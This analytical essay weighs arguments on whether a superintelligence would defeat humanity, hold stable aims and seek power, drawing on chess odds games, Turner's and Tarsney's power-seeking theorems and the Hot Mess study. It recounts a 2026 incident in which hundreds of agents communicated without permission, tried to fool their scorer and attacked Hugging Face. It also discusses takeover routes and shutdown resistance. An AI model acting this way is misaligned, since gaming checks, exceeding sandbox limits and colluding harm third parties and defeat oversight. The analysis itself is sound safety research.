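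Chess is different from a lottery or melting ice because choosing at random changes the result. A lottery player who chooses at random still loses, and ice melts through random motion anyway. But RandomBlue, a chess program that moves at random, will lose to any competent player. Deep Blue's wins were rare among the sequences of moves it could have played, and it reached them because it chose its moves to win. An ice cube in hot water also has no opponent trying to keep it frozen.

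A conflict with an AI would be like chess in both respects, since the AI would be choosing its actions to get a result and people would be trying to stop it. Hardly any of a computer's possible random actions would overthrow a government. So the lottery and the ice cube show that one can be sure of a result without knowing the details, but they are poor guides to how sure to be of this one. Quirk similarly complains that the physics comparison suggests a confidence close to that of a natural law. In their final chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite an easy call that failed. Anyone told in 1972 that Vesna Vulović's plane had broken up in mid-air would have said that she was dead, but she survived.

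Quirk finds it easy to conclude that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to, or that it would refuse to serve its makers. One reason Quirk gives is that there are many routes to victory and only one has to work, so a reader who finds one scenario implausible hasn't refuted the claim. If an AI had ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But if the first failure exposed the AI and people shut it down, it would get only one attempt, with a 20% chance of success. Having many routes helps most when an AI can fail without anyone noticing, or can tell beforehand which route will work.

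### What the forecast needs

To predict that a chess program will beat you, you need to know what it is trying to do, that the two of you are really competing, that it is much more skilled than you, and that skill decides the game. You can know all of this without knowing its moves, so the symmetric-ignorance objection fails if it relies only on ignorance of the moves. But you could also be ignorant of these other things, and that would weaken the forecast.

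If we suppose a conflict, we have already supposed a contest and an AI that is trying not to lose it. But no rules define a win in this contest, as they do in chess. An AI might need only to keep people from switching it off, or might settle for control of some territory. People could lose a great deal and still be alive. The forecast that fits the chess comparison is that the AI would get what it was fighting for, and how bad that would be depends on its aims.

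A superintelligence is, by definition, far more skilled than people, and at almost everything. The breadth matters because skill at one thing often doesn't carry over to another. *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares* reports an experiment in which over 6,000 chess players played a game where the aim is to guess close to some fraction of the average guess. Grandmasters played it much as other people do. A chess program is narrower still. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a novice who can't imagine every move the program might make, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice would lose that assurance with an AI that was better than people at almost everything.

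However, the first AI to come into conflict with people might not be a superintelligence. If it were only somewhat better than the people opposing it, skill would give it a much smaller edge. In chess, a 100-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.64. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would have advantages besides cleverness. As AI Frontiers summarises their argument, even an AI comparable to a moderately gifted human genius would outcompete us, because it could copy itself almost instantly, coordinate all the copies toward one goal, and think much faster than a person, without breaks.

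### Where more intelligence stops helping

In some contests, greater skill can't decide the result. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult can always force a draw. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses by rolling a die will on average win a third of the throws, draw a third and lose a third, however clever the opponent is, because the rolls have no pattern to exploit.

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson look for similar limits in the physics of chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow exponentially until prediction becomes impossible. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the historical average. Greater intelligence extends the range of prediction only slowly. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would allow about ten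 more doublings, or 20 more days, before the forecast became useless. Measurements a million times more precise would add only about 40 days in total. At the scale of atoms, quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty for any measurement.

Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, though they say the question is still open. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't always tell how they would respond. They still accept that a machine could undoubtedly do far better than we do at many tasks.

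Several commenters under the post said that an agent doesn't need to predict something in order to steer it. Nobody can forecast a pinball's path for long, but a good player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. People also deal with weather by building roofs. The commenters added that human manipulators can't predict their victims' brains either, yet do well enough. These replies seem right to me about most of what an AI would need to do in a conflict, since an AI that can watch the results and adjust doesn't need a long forecast. But one commenter pointed out that steering a chaotic system takes continual intervention. An AI that lost contact with the people it was manipulating would soon lose its hold on them, and opponents who were also watching and adjusting could undo much of its work.

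Complexity that neither side can fully predict may even favour the stronger side. For example, in a November 2025 match in Jerusalem, a chess program started each game with fewer pieces than its human opponents. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), an account by the program's developers, the Leela Chess Zero project, says the program kept the positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something.

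### Starting with fewer pieces

A superintelligence would presumably begin a conflict with much less than humanity has. It might control some computers and money, while people had the armies, factories and power stations. In chess, a stronger player can give a weaker one a handicap, called "odds", by starting without a pawn, a knight, a rook or even the queen. Odds games therefore give a rough measure of how much material a given gap in skill is worth.

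titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes playing Stockfish at various odds with a rating of about 1100, which is that of a casual player. By 2016 Stockfish had a rating of 3378, and in normal chess the formula would give such an amateur about two points from a million games. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. The method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen 30. If each side then loses 20 points in equal trades, the amateur has 19 left against 10, so a lead of 30% has become a lead of 90%. At rook odds the amateur needed about 50 games to win one.

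Stockfish isn't built for this, however. It assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, which is a poor way to play from a position that would be lost against good replies. The Leela odds bots are versions of another program, adapted to play human opponents with pieces missing, and they do far better:

| Human side | Program's handicap | Result for the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur rated about 1100 | Stockfish without a queen | Lost 1 game in 10 |
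| Amateur rated about 1100 | Stockfish without a rook | First win after about 50 games |
| 17 players rated 1900 to 2463, long games | Leela without a rook | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Hikaru Nakamura, blitz | Leela without a rook | 2 wins, 5 draws, 7 losses |
| Hikaru Nakamura, blitz | Leela without a knight | Lost 14–2 |

Nakamura is one of the strongest grandmasters in the world. Kaufman says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that he was surprised to lose the rook match, especially by such a score. In Jerusalem the humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. Nobody beat it with a Stockfish-measured accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with accuracies above 90%. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in long games Leela would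 be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 if it gave up a rook, and about 2600 if it gave up a knight.

These results support the sceptic in one way, because enough material does beat skill. An international master with an extra queen should easily beat any program in a long game. But the results also show how badly people can misjudge how much material is enough. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, it had seemed obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook would beat a superhuman program in long games. People underestimated the machine even though they had studied chess for centuries and knew all the rules, and we know much less about how much intelligence it would take to make up for an army.

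People also get much more out of an advantage in material when they have time to think. In games of about three minutes a side against players in the world's top 50, Leela without its rook performed at a rating of 2909. In the long games in Jerusalem, it performed at 2321. A slow conflict that people noticed early would therefore suit them better than a fast one.

A real conflict differs from chess in ways that help both sides. A chess player can't use captured pieces, but an AI could earn money, break into computers and persuade people to work for it. An AI that planned well also wouldn't start a fight it expected to lose if it could wait and quietly build up its resources first. On the other hand, people might be able to unplug the AI if they caught it early, which a chess player can't do to win a game. I think the AI's ability to wait is the most important difference, because it could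 remove the handicap before anyone knew there was a conflict. Whether it could wait would depend on how closely people were watching it.

### Experiments, factories and rivals

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus thinks people could have made each step harder by securing the AI's files and the laboratories, or by having cheap AI systems read everything the powerful one writes. These measures work best before a conflict begins.

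A superintelligence that needed new weapons would also have to make them, and experiments take time however fast one thinks. Suppose a research project takes ten years, eight of them spent thinking and two waiting for experiments to run. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need two years, so it would be only five times faster. Kraus reports a reply from Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that a superintelligence would rely on computer simulations and learn more from existing data. It would also design things with enough margin to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. In the example, an AI that needed a quarter as many experiments and ran each of them twice as fast would finish in three months.

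Kraus grants that these methods could speed things up a great deal, but doubts that they would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. That doubt about a particular invention seems fair, but it is weaker evidence that the AI would lose, since the AI might not need any new invention. It could use existing weapons or set human groups against one another.

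Kraus also objects that humans might not face the AI alone. By the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, there could be billions of other highly capable AI agents, many of which might want to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus responds that making AIs loyal might be easier than they think, and that it wouldn't have to work perfectly to prevent most of them from colluding. If Kraus is right, we should compare the superintelligence's skill with that of humans and their AIs together, and the gap could be small.

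### A contest with no past results

A chess rating summarises past games. Nobody has fought a superintelligence, so we have no results from which to rate one. We also can't extrapolate from other contests, as we do in chess, because putting a superintelligence and humanity on the same scale would require opponents that both had fought.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss conflicts between human groups with unequal technology. Quirk quotes their comparison with the Aztecs facing guns, and Kraus their comparison with a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. These cases support the claim that people can lose to weapons they hadn't known were possible. But the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so the example is about technology, not intelligence. Guns also weren't the only reason the Spanish won. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, and many thousands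 of Tlaxcalans, who were enemies of the Aztecs, fought on the Spanish side. The Tlaxcalans' role arguably makes the comparison more worrying, because it shows a small force winning by recruiting allies on the spot. There are also plenty of cases where the side with better technology didn't win. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam but withdrew without getting what it had fought for.

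Without a record, anyone forecasting the winner has to allow for the possibility that the conditions that make chess predictable don't hold. If you are 80% sure that they hold, and think the AI would win 99% of the time if they do and half the time if they don't, your overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89%. If you are only 50% sure that they hold, it is about 75%. In both cases, nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the conditions hold. Raising the 99% by assuming a cleverer AI therefore changes the estimate very little.

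The numbers should depend on the AI. For a superintelligence with internet access and several years to prepare unnoticed, I would put the chance that the conditions hold well above 80%, because it could make up for a lack of resources before the conflict began. For a moderately superhuman system that people caught early, while it still depended on its makers' computers, I would put the chance below 50%, and I would expect the AI to lose most of the conflicts in which the conditions did not hold.

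## Judging whether it would have stable aims at all

Anyone who predicts that Stockfish will win assumes that it will still be trying to win on move 30. Its programmers, like Deep Blue's, built in that aim. The program scores positions by how good they are for its own side and plays toward the best score on every move. If an equally skilled engine rolled a die before each move and played to lose whenever it rolled a six, it would find some brilliant moves but also give away its queen, so you could predict little about the result from its skill.

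The airport example also depends on a stable aim. Yudkowsky could predict that he would reach the airport without predicting each turn because his friend would have driven around any closed road to get there. A driver who knew the city just as well but chose a new destination at every junction might never arrive.

A forecaster can tolerate lapses in an agent's aim as long as something brings the agent back to it. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance at each step of dropping its aim. If it never picks the aim up again, the chance that it is still pursuing the aim after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But if it has an even chance at each later step of returning to the aim, it will be pursuing the aim about 98% of the time in the long run.

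The definition of a superintelligence doesn't settle whether it would have stable aims. A system could be superb at planning for whoever asked and have no aims of its own. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls it a matter of debate whether a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent at all. But he expects developers to build agents on purpose, because a system that carries out long plans by itself can replace paid work. A language model isn't much of an agent on its own, but it becomes more like one when the software around it gives it an objective, carries out its plans and reports the results.

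### Bostrom's three routes to a prediction

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom gave three ways to predict something about a superintelligent agent without following its thoughts. The first is to look at its design. If programmers can build an agent that stably pursues a goal they chose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and more effectively the smarter it is. We could even predict this before the agent exists, if we found out who will build it and what they want. In his reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom also suggested listing the values that influential people would plausibly hold when the first superintelligence arrived. Each value would define an "attractor", a state of the world containing as much of that value as possible, and the world would probably settle into one of them.

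This route works for Stockfish, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argue that it fails for the AI systems people are building. They consider what it could mean to know such a system's utility function, which ranks outcomes by the system's preferences. If the function just summarises what the system tends to do, you have to predict its behaviour before you can write the function down. If the system learned the function in training, you can't be sure which function it learned. They imagine a robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth. Once it gets some red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to seek red ground. Writing the function in by hand would solve the problem, but developers train today's most promising systems instead of writing in their goals.

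Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, more ambitiously, that no simple method could tell us whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely. If such a method existed, the system could apply it to itself and learn the result of its own deliberation before deliberating, which they think is impossible. But this argument concerns predicting a deliberation with certainty, which is too high a standard. Most people can predict with great confidence, without first weighing the reasons, that they won't decide to burn their house down tonight. This is easy because their aims are settled, so the argument is strongest when applied to an agent whose aims are still open to revision.

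Bostrom's second route is inheritance. If someone made a superintelligence by copying a human brain in fine detail and then enhancing the copy, it might keep the person's motives, though Bostrom warned that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. Nobody has made such a copy. Training a language model on human writing resembles inheritance, but the model learns to imitate many different motives, and we can't tell from the training data which of them, if any, it will act on.

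The third route relies on instrumental convergence, so it doesn't require knowing the goal. The smarter an agent is, the more likely it is to notice which means would help it. Arbital's contributors, whom Yampolskiy quotes, make the related point that if we found a giant alien machine and saw that it collected and distributed energy efficiently, we could guess that somebody had designed it for a purpose, even if we never learned what the purpose was. But we can't inspect an AI that doesn't exist yet, so we have to assume that it has a purpose.

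Each of Bostrom's routes starts with an agent that already pursues some goal. The routes help predict what such an agent would want or do, but showing that a superintelligence would be such an agent requires a separate argument.

### Whether losses would make it coherent

The best-known attempt to supply that case starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A and pays a cent for C, another for B, and a third for A. It now holds what it started with and is three cents poorer, and the trades can begin again. Economists call this a money pump.

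John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few conditions, one of which rules out circles like this, then the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. This means each outcome can be assigned a number *u* so that the agent always picks the option with the highest value of Σ *p·u*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. According to Tarsney, Yudkowsky applied this theorem to AI by arguing that agents that violate the conditions are open to sure losses, and that training and competition punish losses, so any sufficiently optimised agent should end up looking like an expected-utility maximiser. Tarsney is sceptical of this reasoning, though his own proofs about power assume expected-utility maximisation, an assumption he calls substantive.

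Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the conclusion is nearly empty because the theorem lets *u* assign values to anything, including complete histories of what the agent did. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises expected utility if *u* is 1 for every history in which it twitches at each moment and 0 for every other history. You can construct a utility function like this for any behaviour, so learning that an AI maximises expected utility wouldn't let you predict anything it will do.

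A defender can answer that *u* should assign values only to states of the world, such as who holds how much money, which rules out the twitching robot. This makes the theorem informative, but only by assuming that the agent cares about how the world ends up, which is most of what the argument was supposed to show. The money pump has the same gap, because the trader loses only if it cares about the three cents. A trader that enjoyed trading would consider three cents a fair price for three trades.

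The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked a different condition, which says that an agent must be able to compare any two options. Suppose an AI cannot compare a job X with a very different job Y. It prefers X+, a slightly better version of X, to X, but cannot compare X+ with Y either. It looks exploitable, since it might swap X+ for Y and then Y for X, ending up worse off than it began. Thornley replies that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up X+, it would refuse X, so it would avoid the sure loss without being an expected-utility maximiser. Adam Bales, also a philosopher, examined the argument from exploitation separately and concluded that it fails too.

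These criticisms leave open whether a superintelligence would have stable aims. Thornley's agent might work on Y for years without wavering. Yudkowsky's friend presumably has some circular preferences, as most people do, and could still drive to the airport. Coherence in the theorem's sense is much stricter than the steadiness a forecaster needs, and evidence for steadiness has to come from how AI systems behave.

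### Erratic and systematic failure

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. Similarly, one bad darts player might land every dart in a tight cluster to the left of the bullseye, while another scatters them all over the wall. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance, and with squared errors the total is bias² + variance. Hägele and colleagues ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and calculated the fraction of its error that came from variance, which they call error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no pattern.

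They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI risk. On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared runs on the same question. Runs that happened to be longer than the median were markedly more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

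Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become more erratic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, they improved faster at locating that point than at keeping to the program's path. The researchers also ran a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent were ranked less coherent. The survey is weak evidence, since people know more about the conflicting goals of a university than about those of a lizard.

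Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If that held for a superintelligence, it would undercut the forecasts that it would win, seek power and cause harm.

However, the way the measure is calculated weakens this conclusion. For the programming tasks, they scored each run by which tests its code passed. Suppose a model passes a certain test with probability *p*. Its average error on the test is 1 − *p*, the variance part is *p*(1 − *p*), and dividing the variance part by the average error gives *p*. A model that passes 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.1, and one that passes 90% of the time has 0.9. The better model gets a higher incoherence score simply because it fails less often. Over many tests, the measure also depends on whether the model fails the same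 tests each time, so this arithmetic doesn't explain all their results. For example, it can't explain why larger models became less incoherent on easy multiple-choice questions, where error was calculated differently.

Erratic answers are also compatible with a steady aim. A student who doesn't know the chemistry may guess differently every time while still trying to pass the exam. Hägele and colleagues reduced this problem by having the frontier models give a probability for each answer, so that their uncertainty could be measured. Their questions about AI risk come closer to testing aims. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run when asked about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a stable aim of staying switched on.

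The researchers offer two reasons to expect the pattern to last. The first is that only a tiny share of the ways a complicated system could behave involve steadily optimising a fixed objective. That is true, but only a tiny share of possible programs play good chess, and programmers still wrote some. How hard it is to get steadiness depends on how strongly training selects for it. The second reason is better: random errors pile up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. When the researchers averaged the answers of groups of up to 32 runs, variance was inversely proportional to group size, but they point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo what it did and try again.

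Hägele and colleagues believe the training objective in their tasks matched what people wanted. Where it doesn't match, they worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve, so their result might not apply.

### Seven hundred agents with a common purpose

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

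METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They read the agents' written reasoning to find out why so many had joined. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task within hours, as Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, recounts. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR had AI models label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

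| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of them were motivated mainly by the scorer, and around 30 by solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. It also found that many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help, and joined in hoping to find something interesting.

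OpenAI's two accounts differ somewhat in emphasis. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents were looking to cheat by finding solutions online, and describes the case as an outlier produced by a rare combination of events. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind it: gaming the test, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from one another. It adds that the agents' belief about the scorer was false. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so their effort could not have improved their scores.

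The behaviour METR and OpenAI found is hard to describe as a hot mess. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. Stuck agents that could talk to each other failed in much the same direction. They also had the kind of correction that Hägele and colleagues expected to be scarce. One agent that was running out of time handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of others.

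That 90% overstates how uniform the agents were, because they were reading one another's messages and so weren't independent runs. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never appeared on the board. The attack looks like a rare, erratic failure if every run is counted, but systematic if only the agents on the board are. How steady a superintelligence looks will likewise depend on how narrowly forecasters describe its situation.

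The individual agents were less steady than the group. Some abandoned their own tasks to work on whatever might be useful to the others, and some ruined their own chances in order to run an experiment for the rest. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused to take part. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. An aim that depends this much on the setting is a poor match for the fixed goal in the chess comparison.

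### Whether anyone could have foreseen the aim

The incident also lets us check whether an AI's aim is easier to foresee than its actions. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) lists what she got wrong when she joined the investigation for METR. She already knew about the attack and assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. She had to read their reasoning to learn that most of them already had a way to get the answers and wanted to understand the scorer. The numbers involved, the messaging and the agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves for each other also surprised her.

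Cotra got the immediate aim wrong, but the broader one was predictable. Developers have known for years that trained systems look for unintended ways to score well. OpenAI's example is a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that learned to circle, collecting the same targets, and never finished the race. In June 2026, it would have been safe to forecast that some agents with impossible tasks would try to cheat, but not that hundreds of them would attack Hugging Face.

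Some of the conduct was also foreseeable. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. When OpenAI later searched the training records, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surroundings had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI made that search with hindsight, though, so someone could have found this pattern earlier but might not have known what to look for.

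A forecaster could have known the agents' aim and still predicted their behaviour wrongly. Someone who knew that the agents wanted a passing score, had a way to get one, and faced no checks on their method would have predicted that they would hand in the answer and stop. The agents did something else because they were mistaken about the scorer. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing its beliefs as well as its aim. A superintelligence would probably make fewer such mistakes, so its conduct would be easier to infer from its aim, but only for a forecaster who knew the relevant facts as well as it did.

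### How long an aim has to last

Developers have strong reasons to make AI agents persistent. OpenAI's technical report calls persistence crucial for solving complex tasks, and adds that the longer the model could work, the more likely it was to explore beyond its limits and join the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken, which should limit this particular failure, but it will still want agents that can persist when a task isn't broken.

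An AI that far exceeded people at planning and could run long projects by itself would be of little use if it couldn't hold an aim for the length of a project, so a probability above 80% that it would do so seems reasonable. There is much less support for the claim that a single set of final goals would govern what it did across every project, user and setting. One argument is that an agent with such goals has reason to protect them. Tarsney gives the standard case of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and would resist anyone who tried to make it want fewer. This explains why such goals might last, but not how they would arise. With today's systems as the main guide, it is hard to narrow the probability of such goals to less than a range of 30% to 80%.

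The two probabilities matter for different kinds of conflict. The attack on Hugging Face took about three days and needed only an aim that lasted for one project. An AI that quietly built up resources for years before anyone noticed a conflict would need an aim that lasted for years.

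## Judging whether it would seek power when its aims are unknown

People who predict that a superintelligence would seek power accept that nobody knows what it would want. If instrumental convergence holds, they say, we should expect the agent to pursue money, computers and freedom from interference whatever its goal. Doubters often point out that the goal is unknown, but this does not weaken the argument. A critic has to show that these means are less useful than they seem, that an agent might find them useful and still not pursue them, or that the argument relies on an unstated assumption about which goals are likely.

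### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers take special precautions, even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for people's safety. Being turned off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it win more. Omohundro expected any sufficiently advanced AI to have several such "drives", including drives to improve itself, keep its goals unchanged, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

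Deep Blue showed none of these drives, because it considered only moves on the board and had no way to represent a power cable or a second computer. Omohundro's argument applies to a system that can reason about the wider world and its own place in it, as a superintelligence could by definition. He described the drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. He listed survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources, and said these would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent will do so. An AI whose only goal was to be switched off would refute Yampolskiy's claim but not Bostrom's.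 However, Bostrom's "a wide range" is vague, and nobody can check his claim without some way of counting goals.

### A vote among reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues found a way to count the aims that would lead an agent to seek power. They describe the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects as reward when it visits that state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible, and they use it to represent a highly intelligent agent.

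Their example map has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter an "off" state that it can never leave, or go through a hallway to the left or right. Each hallway leads to two more states. The agent can stay in only one of the two on the left, but in either of the two on the right.

If a reward function makes going left the best choice, swapping the numbers on the left with those on the matching states on the right makes going right best, because the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left. So every reward function that makes left best has a partner that makes right best. Some reward functions make right best both before and after the swap, because the right side has an extra option. Among all the ways of rearranging the same numbers on the map, at least as many therefore make right best as make left best. This is what Turner and colleagues mean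 when they say that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions.

The same kind of count favours staying on over switching off. Suppose one state is worth 1 and the other seven are worth 0, and the agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time. Of the eight places to put the 1, only the off state itself makes it best to switch off, while four make it best to stay on. The other three are the starting state and the hallways. The agent passes through these only once, so a reward there doesn't affect its long-run average. In the video game Pac-Man, where the off state is the "game over" screen, the player can reach thousands of other final situations by staying alive. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

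They also define a state's power as the best reward the agent can get from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, since the agent can only get that state's reward. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

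Turner and colleagues say their proofs cover only optimal policies on finite maps that the agent can see in full, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others, and their claim that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense is a conjecture. Clark's preprint *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two later theorems that relax some of the assumptions. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many decision rules that aren't optimal, and in 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both results are proofs about idealised agents, not measurements of trained ones.

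### Counting sheep

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much the share of reward functions favouring a choice depends on how someone draws the map. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states among which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. The agent does only harmless internal things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. On the eight-state map, replacing the off state with a hundred Dreamland states gives 107 places to put the single reward, and 100 of them would send the agent to Dreamland for good.

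If that result is right, developers could make their AIs safe by offering them a Dreamland. If it is wrong, it must be because a clever agent would see that the hundred states are nearly the same and treat them as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but points out that anyone who accepts it has stopped trusting the count of states, which the case against the off state relied on. The principle of indifference had the same problem, because the probability of harm changed with the number of harmless futures on the list.

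A defender can reply that states of the outside world differ in ways agents often care about, such as whether a disease has a cure, while two rounds of sheep-counting hardly differ. I think this is correct, because developers build AI agents to get things done in the world. But the reply uses information about what the agent's goals concern, so the prediction no longer rests on ignorance alone.

Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about the agent we actually have from a vote among rearranged goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives these two outcomes, we would describe a possible person who would rather rob her, but he didn't avoid being that person by luck. An AI's training would likewise make some goals much more likely than their rearrangements. Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They say we should expect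 an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking if we know nothing else, but that designers usually try to specify a good one.

### What ignorance alone can rank

Tarsney investigated how much follows if we assume almost nothing about the agent's goals or surroundings. His agent maximises expected utility in a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes.

He represents our ignorance of the agent's goals as a probability distribution over utility functions. The distribution has to be symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probability the same, so we don't expect the agent to prefer forests to paperclips or the reverse. It also has to give some probability to every region of the possible utility functions, and zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally, because such an agent has no goals. He assumes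 nothing else, not even that high and low utilities are equally common.

Tarsney then asks how likely the agent is to choose the more powerful of two branches, and separates three strengths of convergence:

| Strength of convergence | What the agent does, whatever symmetric distribution we use |
|---|---|
| Weak | It is at least as likely to choose the more powerful branch as the other |
| Strict | It is more likely to choose the more powerful branch |
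| Absolute | It chooses the more powerful branch with probability 1 |

He defines power as the range of probabilities over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one branch offers everything another offers and more, the agent can't do worse there, and with some utility functions it does better, so this kind of power is strictly convergent. If the larger branch extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent can always shift a little more probability toward something it prefers, and the convergence is absolute. Extra money or computing power might come close to this by raising an agent's chance of success at anything it tries. The agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

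These results give some support to the older claims about survival and information. Destroying the agent leaves it only one possible future. If it survives, it could get roughly the same future by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information can't reduce the agent's options either, since the agent could ignore it.

Real choices, however, nearly always close off something. An AI that breaks out of its developer's control gains freedom of action but loses the developer's trust. Tarsney therefore looked at a looser comparison, in which one branch counts as more powerful than another if it contains a copy of the other with the outcomes relabelled, much like the swap on Turner's map. That gives weak convergence, and it gives strict convergence if the copy lies inside the larger set without touching its boundary.

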